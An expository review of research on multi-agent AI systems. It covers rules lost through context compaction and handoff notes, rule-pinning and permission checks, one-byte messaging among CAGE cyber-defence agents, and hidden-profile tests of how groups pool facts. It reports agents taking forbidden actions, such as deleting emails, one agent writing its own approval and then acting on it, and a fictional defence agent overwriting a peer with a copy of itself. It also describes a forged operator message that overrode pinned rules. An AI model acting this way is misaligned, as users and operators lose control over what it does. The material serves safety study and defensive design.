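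None of the 100 sessions contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the rule. When the scripted user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with a deletion fell to 13.

The 100 sessions are not fully independent. The researchers ran the agent up to the compaction point 20 times, then continued each run five times with different wordings of "keep going." The finding of zero deletions therefore comes from 20 separate runs, and the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 14%. The later sessions likewise share 20 summaries, only five of which kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Even with so few summaries, this gap is good evidence that the missing rule was the main cause.

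The researchers then tested 15 rules of different kinds, such as to draft emails but not send them, or never to give out the user's name. They inserted each rule into long histories of chat, tool use and web research, compacted the histories, and had another model judge whether the compacted version still contained the rule. On average, 17% of the rules remained.

That average combines very different results. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, kept about 50% of the rules, averaged over two summary prompts and three kinds of history. Three open models kept about 9%. Two methods that write no summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns, kept almost nothing. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in the research histories but only 6.7% in the chat histories. The chat histories may be unusually hard because the researchers made them by joining many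 separate conversations, about 128 in the standard set. But rules were also lost from real requests to programming agents, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 rules people had written.

Larger models also lose rules on realistic programming tasks. Salle and colleagues had commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The third that remained is far more than the 2% expected if every compaction had the same independent chance of dropping a rule, since (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02. Either a rule that gets into the first summary has a good chance of staying, or some models are much better than others at keeping rules. The models did differ widely, though the study used only two programming tasks.

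In records of real sessions with programming agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The loss is easy to overlook because the work doesn't suffer much. For the two models with the largest context windows, changing how often compaction occurred had no measurable effect on task scores.

### Company rules and general safety norms

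In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens when someone asks for a forbidden action after compaction. Each episode began with a rule, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. A program, not a language model, checked whether the agent's final action broke it. Chen ran 1,323 episodes across seven models, with 189 in each of seven conditions. The models never broke the rule when they could see the whole history, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after a single compaction.

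For five of the models, a language model judged whether the rule was still in the compacted text. The models violated the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where it remained and 38% of the 315 where it was missing. These totals include episodes in which an attacker interfered, but a separate check on 81 episodes of plain compaction found nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%.

A smaller test gives better evidence that omitting the rule causes violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long history without compaction, so length alone did not cause the violations. Given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to zero. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a comparable pair of runs in which an agent had to prepare to reverse a failed software update without carrying out the reversal. The runs took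 the same first two steps and diverged at the third, when only one still had the full rule.

The risk is much greater for some rules than for others.

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| No email to outside addresses | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the approved channel | 43 |
| No purchase above $100 | 43 |
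| Deploy only in the approved region | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read secret keys | 10 |
| Do not disclose personal data | 0 |
| Do not disable security controls | 0 |

Violations rose by an average of 50 points for the first five rules, which are company-specific, and 6 points for the last four, which are general safety norms. Because of their training, models often refuse requests that violate general norms, even if nobody has stated a rule. But a model has no reason to treat a $150 purchase as forbidden without a specific rule against it. A security team depends on many company-specific rules, such as which servers it may disconnect and whom it must ask first. Standard safety tests would rarely reveal the loss of these rules, since the tests mostly use harms that models already avoid.

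Where the rule is kept also matters. In tests on three models with the five company rules, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software left intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Putting permanent rules in the system message is therefore an easy precaution, provided that the software preserves that message. But only someone who controls the system message can take this precaution, and staff handling an incident will often add rules as they go.

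The 30% figure also depends on how short the summary has to be. Chen used a tight word limit in the main test. When the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the rule's survival rate fell from 88% to 23% and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. An attacker who can add text to the material that a model summarises can also make a rule more likely to disappear.

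### One summariser for several agents

One model can write a summary that a different model acts on. Chen had three models summarise the same kinds of history, then gave each summary to all three models acting as agents, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
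| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke a company rule in 7% of runs (one run) when it used its own summaries and in 53% (eight runs) when it used DeepSeek's. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 70 comparisons. GLM had looked well-behaved mainly because it wrote good summaries.

Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. The summariser's effect is well supported, but the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted on them. When a poor summary omits the rule, the agent's default behaviour determines what it does.

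If one model writes summaries for a whole team, it becomes a single point of failure for the team's rules. Suppose a security team of four agents has a rule that nobody may disconnect the payment server without a manager's approval, and each summary has a 20% chance of dropping it. If each agent has its own summary and the losses are independent, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one agent loses the rule, but only a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴) that all four do. If all four share one summary, there is a 20% chance that they all lose the rule.

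Whether separate summaries are safer depends on how many agents must agree to an action. If any of the four agents can disconnect the server alone, at least one will lack the rule 59% of the time with separate summaries, compared with 20% with a common one. If a second agent must agree, both will lack the rule 4% of the time with separate summaries, but still 20% with a common one. The 4% is optimistic, because summarisers that use the same model and prompt will tend to drop the same rules. A common summariser also lets the company choose the best model for the job and check its output in one place. In Chen's test, GLM's summaries kept violations at 13% or below for all three agents.

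### When one agent hands work to another

An agent may write a summary for another agent even when no context window is full. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such summaries. In each task, a reviewer with full information correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff note, and an executor that could not see the full policy chose an action. The main tests had 1,296 episodes on six model configurations.

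| What happened to the stop condition in the note | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the form's fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

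The note often still mentioned the problem. In one example, a company wanted to send a document to a supplier, but the required security review was missing. The note described the approval as a formality that could follow later. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing but chose to send the document anyway. A check that only looked for the word "approval" in the note would have found nothing wrong.

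The table also shows that a damaged note does not always lead to a forbidden action. Shortening notes over several steps damaged them the most, but led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the condition for someone else. An operator who checks only the final actions will therefore miss much of the damage, which could affect the next agent that relies on the note.

These rates probably overstate what an ordinary team would experience. The researchers designed the test conditions to put pressure on the stop condition. They also told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. In the multi-step tests, a single response simulated the whole sequence, with no separate agents. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, by Li and Wang, in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with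 an orchestrator and subagents. That study used financial rules and a mid-sized model, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to one experiment.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep every rule. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the difficult chat histories, GPT-OSS-120B kept 24.8% of the rules instead of 1.3%, and an Alibaba model kept 37.6% instead of 3.3%. Both models improved greatly but still dropped most of the rules.

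Keeping the complete history doesn't solve the problem either, because a rule within a long history has much less influence than one the model has just read. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B to choose between two actions, one of which the rule forbade. Given a full 100,000-token history of tool use, the model chose the permitted action 65% of the time when the history contained the rule and 46% when it did not. When the rule came directly after a short summary, the model chose the permitted action about 98% of the time.

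Wang and colleagues therefore used a separate small model to read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule into a list. After compaction, the software added the list to the end of the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, and the share of choices that were permitted rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The method requires no change to the main model or the summariser.

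The extractor collects only rules that would still apply if the user moved on to an unrelated question. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox, so the extractor might have discarded it as part of the current task. It also reads only the user's messages, but in a team many rules come from policy documents or other agents. Its capture rate was lowest, at 88%, for rules about permitted actions, which matter most to a security team. It also only adds to its list, so a rule the user later withdrew could stay in force.

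A second method, which Chen calls pinning, starts with a list of rules. The software stores their exact wording where compaction can't change it and reinserts it after every summary. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history, so pinning did not make them too cautious. It also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16.

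Pinning failed when a recent message falsely claimed to be from the operator and to withdraw the rules. Violations rose to 17%, and a label stating that no message could override the rules only reduced them to 10%. Since a model can't reliably identify who wrote its input, Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need a separate channel that messages in the conversation cannot imitate. Pinning also works only for rules that can be written as a sentence, which excludes much of what experienced staff take for granted.

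Pinning ensures that the agent can read the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will obey. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had restated the rule. In one failure, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time. Chen's result of zero comes from episodes with a single request and a single action at the end, whereas the inbox agent had hundreds of messages to work through and many chances to go wrong.

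The wording of a handoff note matters in a similar way. Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and restored four details: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. In a related test, adding only the order to stop also brought the rate to 0%, while adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4%. Without an explicit instruction such as "Do not send until approved," an agent may weigh the missing approval against a deadline.

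An agent can also check its authority before acting, whatever the note contains. Telling the executor to do so reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and giving it a way to look up the permission reduced them to 0%. But 95.3% of the notes were still damaged, so the next agent would need the same check.

A program can compare the final decision with the rules instead. In the system that Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the user's request and turns it into a condition that software can evaluate. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the software caught 78.7% of decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0% for a language model doing the same check. When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, no unsafe decision got through, so the remaining errors came from the orchestrator's initial reading of the request.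 The system signs the list to prevent tampering in transit, but signing doesn't correct errors already in the list. With stricter checks on the initial reading, the system refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

The software can require a person's approval for the most serious actions. If the delete function in the inbox experiment had required a click from the user, losing the rule would have wasted some time, but no emails would have been deleted by mistake. Requiring approval works for actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a message or disconnecting a server. It is much less useful for a rule such as "treat this employee's logins as confidential," which an agent can break with a sentence in an ordinary report.

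Windows Central reports that after the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue it had written her instruction into its memory as a hard rule. That protects the rule from the next compaction only if the software reloads the entry afterwards. In Chen's tests, rules delivered as memory entries were nearly as vulnerable as those in a user's message.

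## Network defence with one-byte messages between agents

In the simulated network CAGE Challenge 4, each defending agent can send its teammates only one byte per step, eight zeros or ones, to tell them about an attack. The exact limit is artificial, but real defenders face similar ones. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, note that network operators often restrict how much data security staff may collect, because collecting it can overload the network.

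### Five defenders with separate views

CAGE Challenge 4 is a competition for automated defenders, organised by a research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that raise its score.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with seven defended zones of 4 to 16 machines each. Four of the five defenders protect one zone each, and the fifth protects the three headquarters zones. An eighth zone, belonging to a contractor, has no defender. The attacker starts there, and nobody can remove it.

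Each defender receives alerts only from its own zones. The simulator reports each alert once and does not store it, so a defender that doesn't record an alert loses it by the next step. A defender can analyse a machine for malicious files, remove hostile processes, restore a machine to a clean state, or block traffic to and from a zone. It can also set up a decoy, a fake service that raises an alert when the attacker touches it. Actions take one to five steps. Restoring a machine takes five, and users can't reach its services during that time.

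The attacker scans for machines and services, breaks in, and gains administrator rights. It can then slow down users' services or stop a critical operational service. A fast scan takes one step and raises an alert 75% of the time, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and raises an alert 25% of the time. The attacker can also appear inside a new zone when a simulated user opens a phishing email, without crossing any boundary that a defender could watch.

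The five defenders share one score, which starts at zero and can only fall. They lose 10 points when the attacker stops the critical service in the later phases of the mission, and 1 to 3 points when a user can't reach a service. They lose another point each time they order a machine restored. On average, the team loses about 60 points in the contractor's zone whatever it does. The best defender that Singh and colleagues trained, H-MARL Expert, averaged −129.5 over 100 games of 500 steps. KEEP, one of the best entries in the competition, scored −193.7.

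### One message worked by hand

The organisers didn't specify what the byte should mean. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, proposed the following code for defenders numbered 0 to 4.

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | One bit for each defender's network, set to 1 if the sender has detected hostile activity coming from it |
| 5 and 6 | The state of the sender's own network: 00 for no compromise, 01 for a scan or remote attack, 10 for an intruder with an ordinary user's rights, 11 for an intruder with administrator rights |
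| 7 | 1 if the sender is waiting for an action to finish, otherwise 0 |

Suppose defender 2 finds an intruder with an ordinary user's rights on one of its machines. It has also detected hostile connections from the networks of defenders 0 and 4, and it is still restoring another machine.

1. Defender 2 sets bits 0 and 4 to 1 and leaves bits 1 to 3 at 0, which gives 10001.
2. It sets bits 5 and 6 to 10 for the intruder with a user's rights.
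3. It sets bit 7 to 1 because the restoration is unfinished.

The complete message is 10001101. Defender 4, which protects the headquarters, can infer from bit 4 that an attack is coming from its own network, even if it has received no alert. Defender 1 can infer that three other networks may be compromised, and it might block traffic from them. Defender 2 can do little until its restoration finishes.

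### What the byte leaves out

The message doesn't identify a machine. The headquarters has between 12 and 48 machines, so defender 4 knows that it should search but not where. Identifying one machine among 48 would take six bits, and the code has no unused bits because all 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 combinations already have a meaning.

Singh and colleagues made the opposite choice and had their defenders send a precise location. Three bits give the zone and four give the machine within it, so machine 13 in zone 5 is 101 1101. The defender of that zone can analyse the suspected machine at once. The location leaves too little room in the byte for an overview, so the message omits how serious the situation is and whether the sender is busy, and is of little use to the other defenders.

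Several other details are missing from the code that Castro and colleagues proposed:

- The time of the activity. The alert behind a bit may be several steps old.
- The sender's certainty. Ordinary users' traffic sometimes triggers alerts, and a false alarm sets the same bit as a confirmed attack.
- The number of machines affected. The code 10 can stand for one compromised machine or a dozen.
- The contractor's network. It has no defender and therefore no bit, so defender 2 can't name the attacker's permanent base as the source of an attack.

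A sender could spread these details over several steps, but a fast scan takes one step and a break-in takes four, so the intruder may have moved to another machine by the end of a five-byte message. The receiver would also have to remember the earlier bytes, and Castro and colleagues gave their language-model defenders only the current observations, the latest bytes and the result of the last action. The model therefore received two warnings from different steps as unrelated facts, even if together they would have revealed an intruder moving through the network.

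The models also misread the code. In several cases, a defender running on OpenAI's o3-mini mistook a message from defender 3 for one from defender 4. A wrong digit in a compact code produces another valid message, so the receiver has no sign of the error. A sentence that named the headquarters would be harder to misread.

### How much the messages help

Castro and colleagues tested teams that used the one-byte messages but did not run the same teams without them. Averaged over several kinds of attacker, a team of five defenders based on KEEP scored −493 and a team running on GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547. The gap is a good reason to prefer trained defenders in this simulator, but the scores don't measure the value of the messages. Castro and colleagues conclude that the language-model defenders communicated effectively, based on o3-mini's explanations of its choices, which cited other defenders'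 warnings as reasons to remove processes or block traffic. This means the messages affected o3-mini's actions, but it doesn't show that they improved them.

The strongest results in the competition suggest that defenders can do well without messages. The original KEEP did not use the byte, and Singh and colleagues treat communication as an optional extension of their design. They explain that each attacking agent scans mostly within its own zone, so a defender rarely sees anything that another defender needs.

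To test messages under more favourable conditions, Singh and colleagues changed both the attacker and the defenders. The new attacker scanned other zones half the time once it knew of them, and the defenders used 90% of their actions on decoys, which reveal where a scan comes from. Under these conditions, defenders that broadcast the location of a suspected machine did somewhat better than silent ones. Singh and colleagues describe the benefit as small and attribute this to phishing, stealthy scans and false alarms. An attacker who arrives by email never touches a decoy in another zone, so the decoys give defenders no location to broadcast.

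Better use of local information had a clearer benefit. When each defender kept a record of its own unresolved alerts, the team's reward improved by 12%. Adding evidence of malicious files improved it by a further 42%, and adding alerts from decoys by another 11%. Developers with a limited budget would do well to start with each agent's own memory.

A warning is also of little use if the receiver would lose too much by acting on it. In another test, the defenders told each other whether their zones showed signs of compromise, so that they could decide when to block traffic between zones. Blocking stops the attacker from spreading, but the defenders lose points because it cuts off legitimate users. When Singh and colleagues removed the penalty for failed user access, the defenders blocked traffic four times as often.

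#### Messages that the agents invented

Contractor and colleagues let the defenders develop their own meanings for messages. They used the same simulator with smaller networks, each with three zones and one defender per zone. Their training method, DIAL, treats a message as a number and adjusts it partly through the receivers' reactions, much as the score adjusts the choice of actions. After training, the software rounds each message to a single bit. The researchers compared DIAL with QMix, a method that uses the state of the whole network during training, after which the agents normally act on their own observations.

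| Game | DIAL with one-bit messages | QMix |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% of threats detected | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network, 50% detected | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| The same, with messages that unlock analysis | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| The same, with blocking allowed too | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| The same, with ordinary users added | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large network, with unlocking and blocking | −26.4 | −43.4 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The DIAL team did slightly worse than the QMix team in the two simplest games and much better in the last three. Messages longer than one bit brought no improvement, probably because one bit is enough to make a defender investigate, and the defender learns the details by investigating. One-bit messages would work less well on a network with thousands of machines, where the defender would need to know where to look.

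In the games where DIAL did better, any message also allowed the defender receiving it to analyse a machine, which it could otherwise do only if it had detected a threat itself. With 50% detection, the DIAL team did worse than QMix without this rule and better with it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the permission to investigate rather than from anything the sender knew. Running the same trained agents with their messages switched off would help to separate the two effects, but the published comparison is with QMix.

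#### How reliable the scores are

A small benefit from messages is hard to detect in CAGE Challenge 4 because the scores vary so much. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran the published defenders and came close to the original results, with −191.3 for KEEP and −131.3 for H-MARL Expert. But two runs of the same defender on the same 100 games could differ by up to 14.9 points, because the defender chooses its actions partly at random.

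They put the standard error of a 100-game average for KEEP at about 6.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 63 points for single games. If messages improved the true average by 10 points, a researcher would need about 620 games with messages and 620 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Castro and colleagues ran two games per test, which is enough to separate −493 from −2,547 but not to detect a 10-point improvement.

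Scores also vary from one training run to the next. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times from different random starting points, its average score ranged from −316.7 to −190.0. If a study trains only one team with messages and one without, a difference between their scores could easily be due to luck in training rather than communication.

The score also includes a penalty unrelated to security. If a defender receives a new order while an earlier action is still running, the simulator discards the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was to restore a machine. The competition's reward tables don't list this penalty, and the standard observation doesn't show whether a defender is busy. Both published defenders check for this themselves. Switching off the check lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 146 points per game, although it carried out exactly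 the same actions. A team that responds to warnings by ordering more restorations could therefore lose points for orders that never had any effect, which would make its messages look less useful than they were.

### Private memory and common information

The experiments give little guidance on what a defender should do with the information it has, given that the others have different information. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use a formal model of this problem. At each step, agent *i* has a private memory *mᵢ*, and all agents have the same common information *c*. One step proceeds as follows:

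1. Each agent chooses an action from what it knows, *uᵢ* = *gᵢ*(*mᵢ*, *c*), where *gᵢ* is its decision rule.
2. The state of the network changes, depending on all the actions and on chance.
3. Each agent receives a new observation *yᵢ* of its own part of the network.
4. Each agent shares a message *zᵢ*, which is some part of *mᵢ*, *uᵢ* and *yᵢ*. A fixed rule determines which part.
5. Each agent updates its private memory, and all the messages become part of *c*.

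The goal is to find the decision rules that maximise expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In CAGE Challenge 4, *zᵢ* is the one-byte message, *c* is the record of all messages so far, and *mᵢ* is a defender's memory of its own alerts.

An agent can't easily choose a good action because the choice depends on what the others will do, which depends on memories it can't see. Zhang and colleagues build on a solution by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis that uses an imaginary coordinator with access only to the common information. The coordinator can't see the private memories, so instead of choosing actions directly, it gives each agent a rule that assigns an action to every possible content of that agent's memory, such as "block if you have an alert now, otherwise do nothing." The agent then applies the rule to its own memory.

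No real coordinator is necessary, because every agent has the common information and can calculate the whole set of rules itself. The calculation uses random simulations, so the agents seed their random number generators with the same value to get the same result. Each agent then knows how every other agent will respond in each case, but not which case that agent is in.

Keeping more information private makes the calculation much harder. For example, two defenders might each choose whether to block and receive one yes-or-no alert per step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defenders can read each other's records in a central database after a one-step delay. Each defender's private memory then holds its last action and its current alert, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 possible contents. A rule assigns an action to each of these, which gives each defender 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and the two defenders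 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules. The pairs can be counted the same way for other delays.

| Delay before sharing | Possible contents of one memory | Possible rules for one defender | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One step | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Two steps | 16 | 65,536 | About 4.3 billion |

### An attack that neither defender can recognise

Zhang and colleagues apply the model to two defenders of a small network in which an attacker must chain several break-ins to reach its goals. There are ten possible break-ins, and each defender can block five. Early break-ins usually trigger the first defender's alarm, and late ones usually trigger the second's. Break-ins in the middle of the network are harder to notice, as each attempt has a 10% chance of triggering the first defender's alarm and a 30% chance of triggering the second's. Each alarm also goes off falsely in 30% of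 steps.

The first defender therefore has an alert in 30% of steps without an attack and in 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% of steps with an attempt in the middle of the network. For the second defender, the figures are 30% and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. An alert multiplies the odds of such an attempt, relative to no attack, by only 37/30 = 1.23 for the first defender and 51/30 = 1.7 for the second.

Suppose both defenders initially put the chance of such an attack at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that any attacker would try again at every step. Both defenders then get alerts three steps in a row.

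- The first defender, using only its own alerts, multiplies the odds by 1.23 three times and arrives at a probability of 17%.
- The second defender multiplies them by 1.7 three times and arrives at 35%.
- With both sets of alerts, the probability is 51%.

If the defenders act only when an attack is more likely than not, neither will act on its own evidence, but their combined evidence is just enough for them to act. With a one-step delay in sharing, each defender knows both sets of alerts from the first two steps but only its own from the third. Their estimates are then 38% and 45%, so both wait. Memory contributes as much as sharing here, since a single pair of alerts would raise the probability only to 19%.

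Acting on the same evidence can also be wasteful. Blocking disrupts ordinary users, so the model applies a penalty of 1 point per step if one defender blocks and 4 if both do. Two defenders that independently decide to block would lose 4 points. The rules calculated from the common information can avoid this by having only one of them block.

Zhang and colleagues found that their planning method improved with more simulations. They didn't compare different amounts of sharing, so the example shows why sharing can matter but not how much it matters in practice. The method also requires defenders that all follow the agreed rules and an accurate simulator of the network.

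That last requirement is a weakness if an attacker takes over one defender. Each defender has the common information, the simulator and the random seed, so the attacker could calculate the other defender's rule. The attacker wouldn't know whether the other defender had an alert, but would know how it would respond to one. The attacker could also send false records to the database, which the honest defender would then use in its planning.

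### Cut off from command, answered by an impostor

The attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 has nine actions, and none of them forges a message. Military planners can't assume that messages will be free of forgery. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents a NATO research group's design for agents that defend vehicles, aircraft and other equipment in battle. The group expects the enemy to jam communications, or friendly forces to keep radio silence, so an agent must be able to act alone.

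The group considers both a star and a mesh. A mesh can keep working if any one agent is lost or cut off, but coordinating its agents and maintaining a common picture of events is harder. Kott and colleagues want each agent to keep sensitive information local and share only what a joint task requires, so that an enemy who captures one agent doesn't get the information held by the others.

An appendix describes an invented scenario that follows one such agent, called Blue-17, for 28 seconds. The times are only illustrative.

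| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35, a hostile program, enters the device that Blue-17 protects |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks its command centre for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer from command, Blue-17 asks two other agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both agents receive the request |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting for replies |
| 12 | Blue-17 cuts off Red-35 and confines it to a decoy environment |
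| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines Blue-23 and then overwrites it with a copy of itself |

Blue-17 took 11.8 seconds to go from detection to containment and spent nearly ten of them waiting for answers. It had requested them because its diagnosis was uncertain and a mistake could have damaged friendly software. A shorter wait would have given Red-35 less time but increased the risk of a wrong decision.

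Silence is hard to interpret because the other agents might be busy, jammed, destroyed or under enemy control. Sending a byte at every step would help a little, since eight zeros would mean that the sender is free and has found nothing, while a missing message would mean that something is wrong. In the scheme that Contractor and colleagues trained, however, an agent whose bit is 0 need not send anything, so a jammed agent looks the same as one with nothing to report.

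Trusting the reply from Blue-23 could have been worse than getting none, because the enemy could have used it to persuade Blue-17 to leave Red-35 alone. The invalid signature prevented that, but a valid signature only shows that the sender had the right key. If the enemy had also obtained Blue-23's key, the false reply would have passed the check.

Blue-17's response to the bad signature is questionable too. It overwrites Blue-23 soon after concluding that Blue-23 may be compromised, but a signature can also be invalid because the message was damaged or because an outsider forged it in Blue-23's name. If one bad signature is enough to get an agent overwritten, an enemy could send forgeries to make healthy agents overwrite each other. The fresh copy would also lack whatever Blue-23 had learned about the attack. And if Blue-17 were the compromised agent, the enemy could spread from one device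 to the next by overwriting other agents.

To keep agents from spreading out of control, Kott and colleagues suggest that several devices should have to approve before an agent copies itself to another device. This would also protect a healthy agent from a mistaken or hostile one, but it requires working communications, which Blue-17 did not have. Three agents are also too few, because reaching agreement takes at least four when one may send false messages and jamming can delay messages indefinitely.

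Kott and colleagues want agents to learn from experience, but they warn against a lesson Blue-17 might draw from such an episode, that requests sent to command are generally fruitless. An agent that stored this as a general rule would not ask even after the jamming ended, and its commanders would lose the chance to correct it.

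## Teams of agents that fail to pool what they know

A defender in CAGE Challenge 4 can send its teammates only one byte per step to warn them. Agents that write to each other in plain language can send far more, yet they often leave out the one fact the others need. Psychologists have studied this failure in human groups since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile test.

In this test, every member of a group receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and some private facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts, but nobody tells the members that their information differs. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 review of such experiments, which found that groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. They also reached the right answer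 less often than groups whose members all had the full set of facts.

### The evacuation problem

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the test for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate after heavy rain. The villagers can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails.

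All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
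| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is impassable. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway.

With any three of the four private facts, the group can rule out only one of the two tempting towns, so it will probably choose the other. Sharing most of the information therefore helps very little. If each private fact had an independent 80% chance of coming up, all four would come up in only 41% of discussions (0.8⁴).

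### Groups compared with single agents

HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' test collection, contains 65 such tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own.

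Across 15 models, an average of 30.1% of agents chose the right answer after discussing a task in a group. Single agents with all the facts chose it 80.7% of the time. Discussion helped most models; none had exceeded 21.7% beforehand. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts. GPT-5-Nano did not improve. A model's score when working alone did not reliably predict its score in a group.

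Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat.

| Right answers on the three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between partial and full information for the human groups and 31% for the agents. This is weak evidence that people pool facts better than agents do, because the comparison covers only 24 human groups and one model.

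The instructions may explain some of the agents' failures. The prompt told them to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that the others had different facts. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed, accuracy on the three tasks rose to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussion did not help, and accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20.

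GPT-4.1's accuracy after discussion fell as groups grew, from 51.4% with three agents to 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven. The decline was uneven (groups of six did better than groups of five), and each size above four was tested on only five tasks.

The design of the tasks may explain why larger groups do worse. Each agent receives one private fact and the group needs all of them, so a group of three must share three facts and a group of seven must share seven. If each fact independently had an 80% chance of being shared, the chance of sharing them all would fall from 51% to 21%, even though each agent was just as likely to share its fact. A security team would have the same problem if it divided the same evidence among more agents, but not if it added an agent that saw the same evidence as an existing one.

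### Bringing out the private facts

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them by having the software put everything each agent knew into its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. These models could work out the answer once they had the facts, so they had failed mainly because the agents didn't share them.

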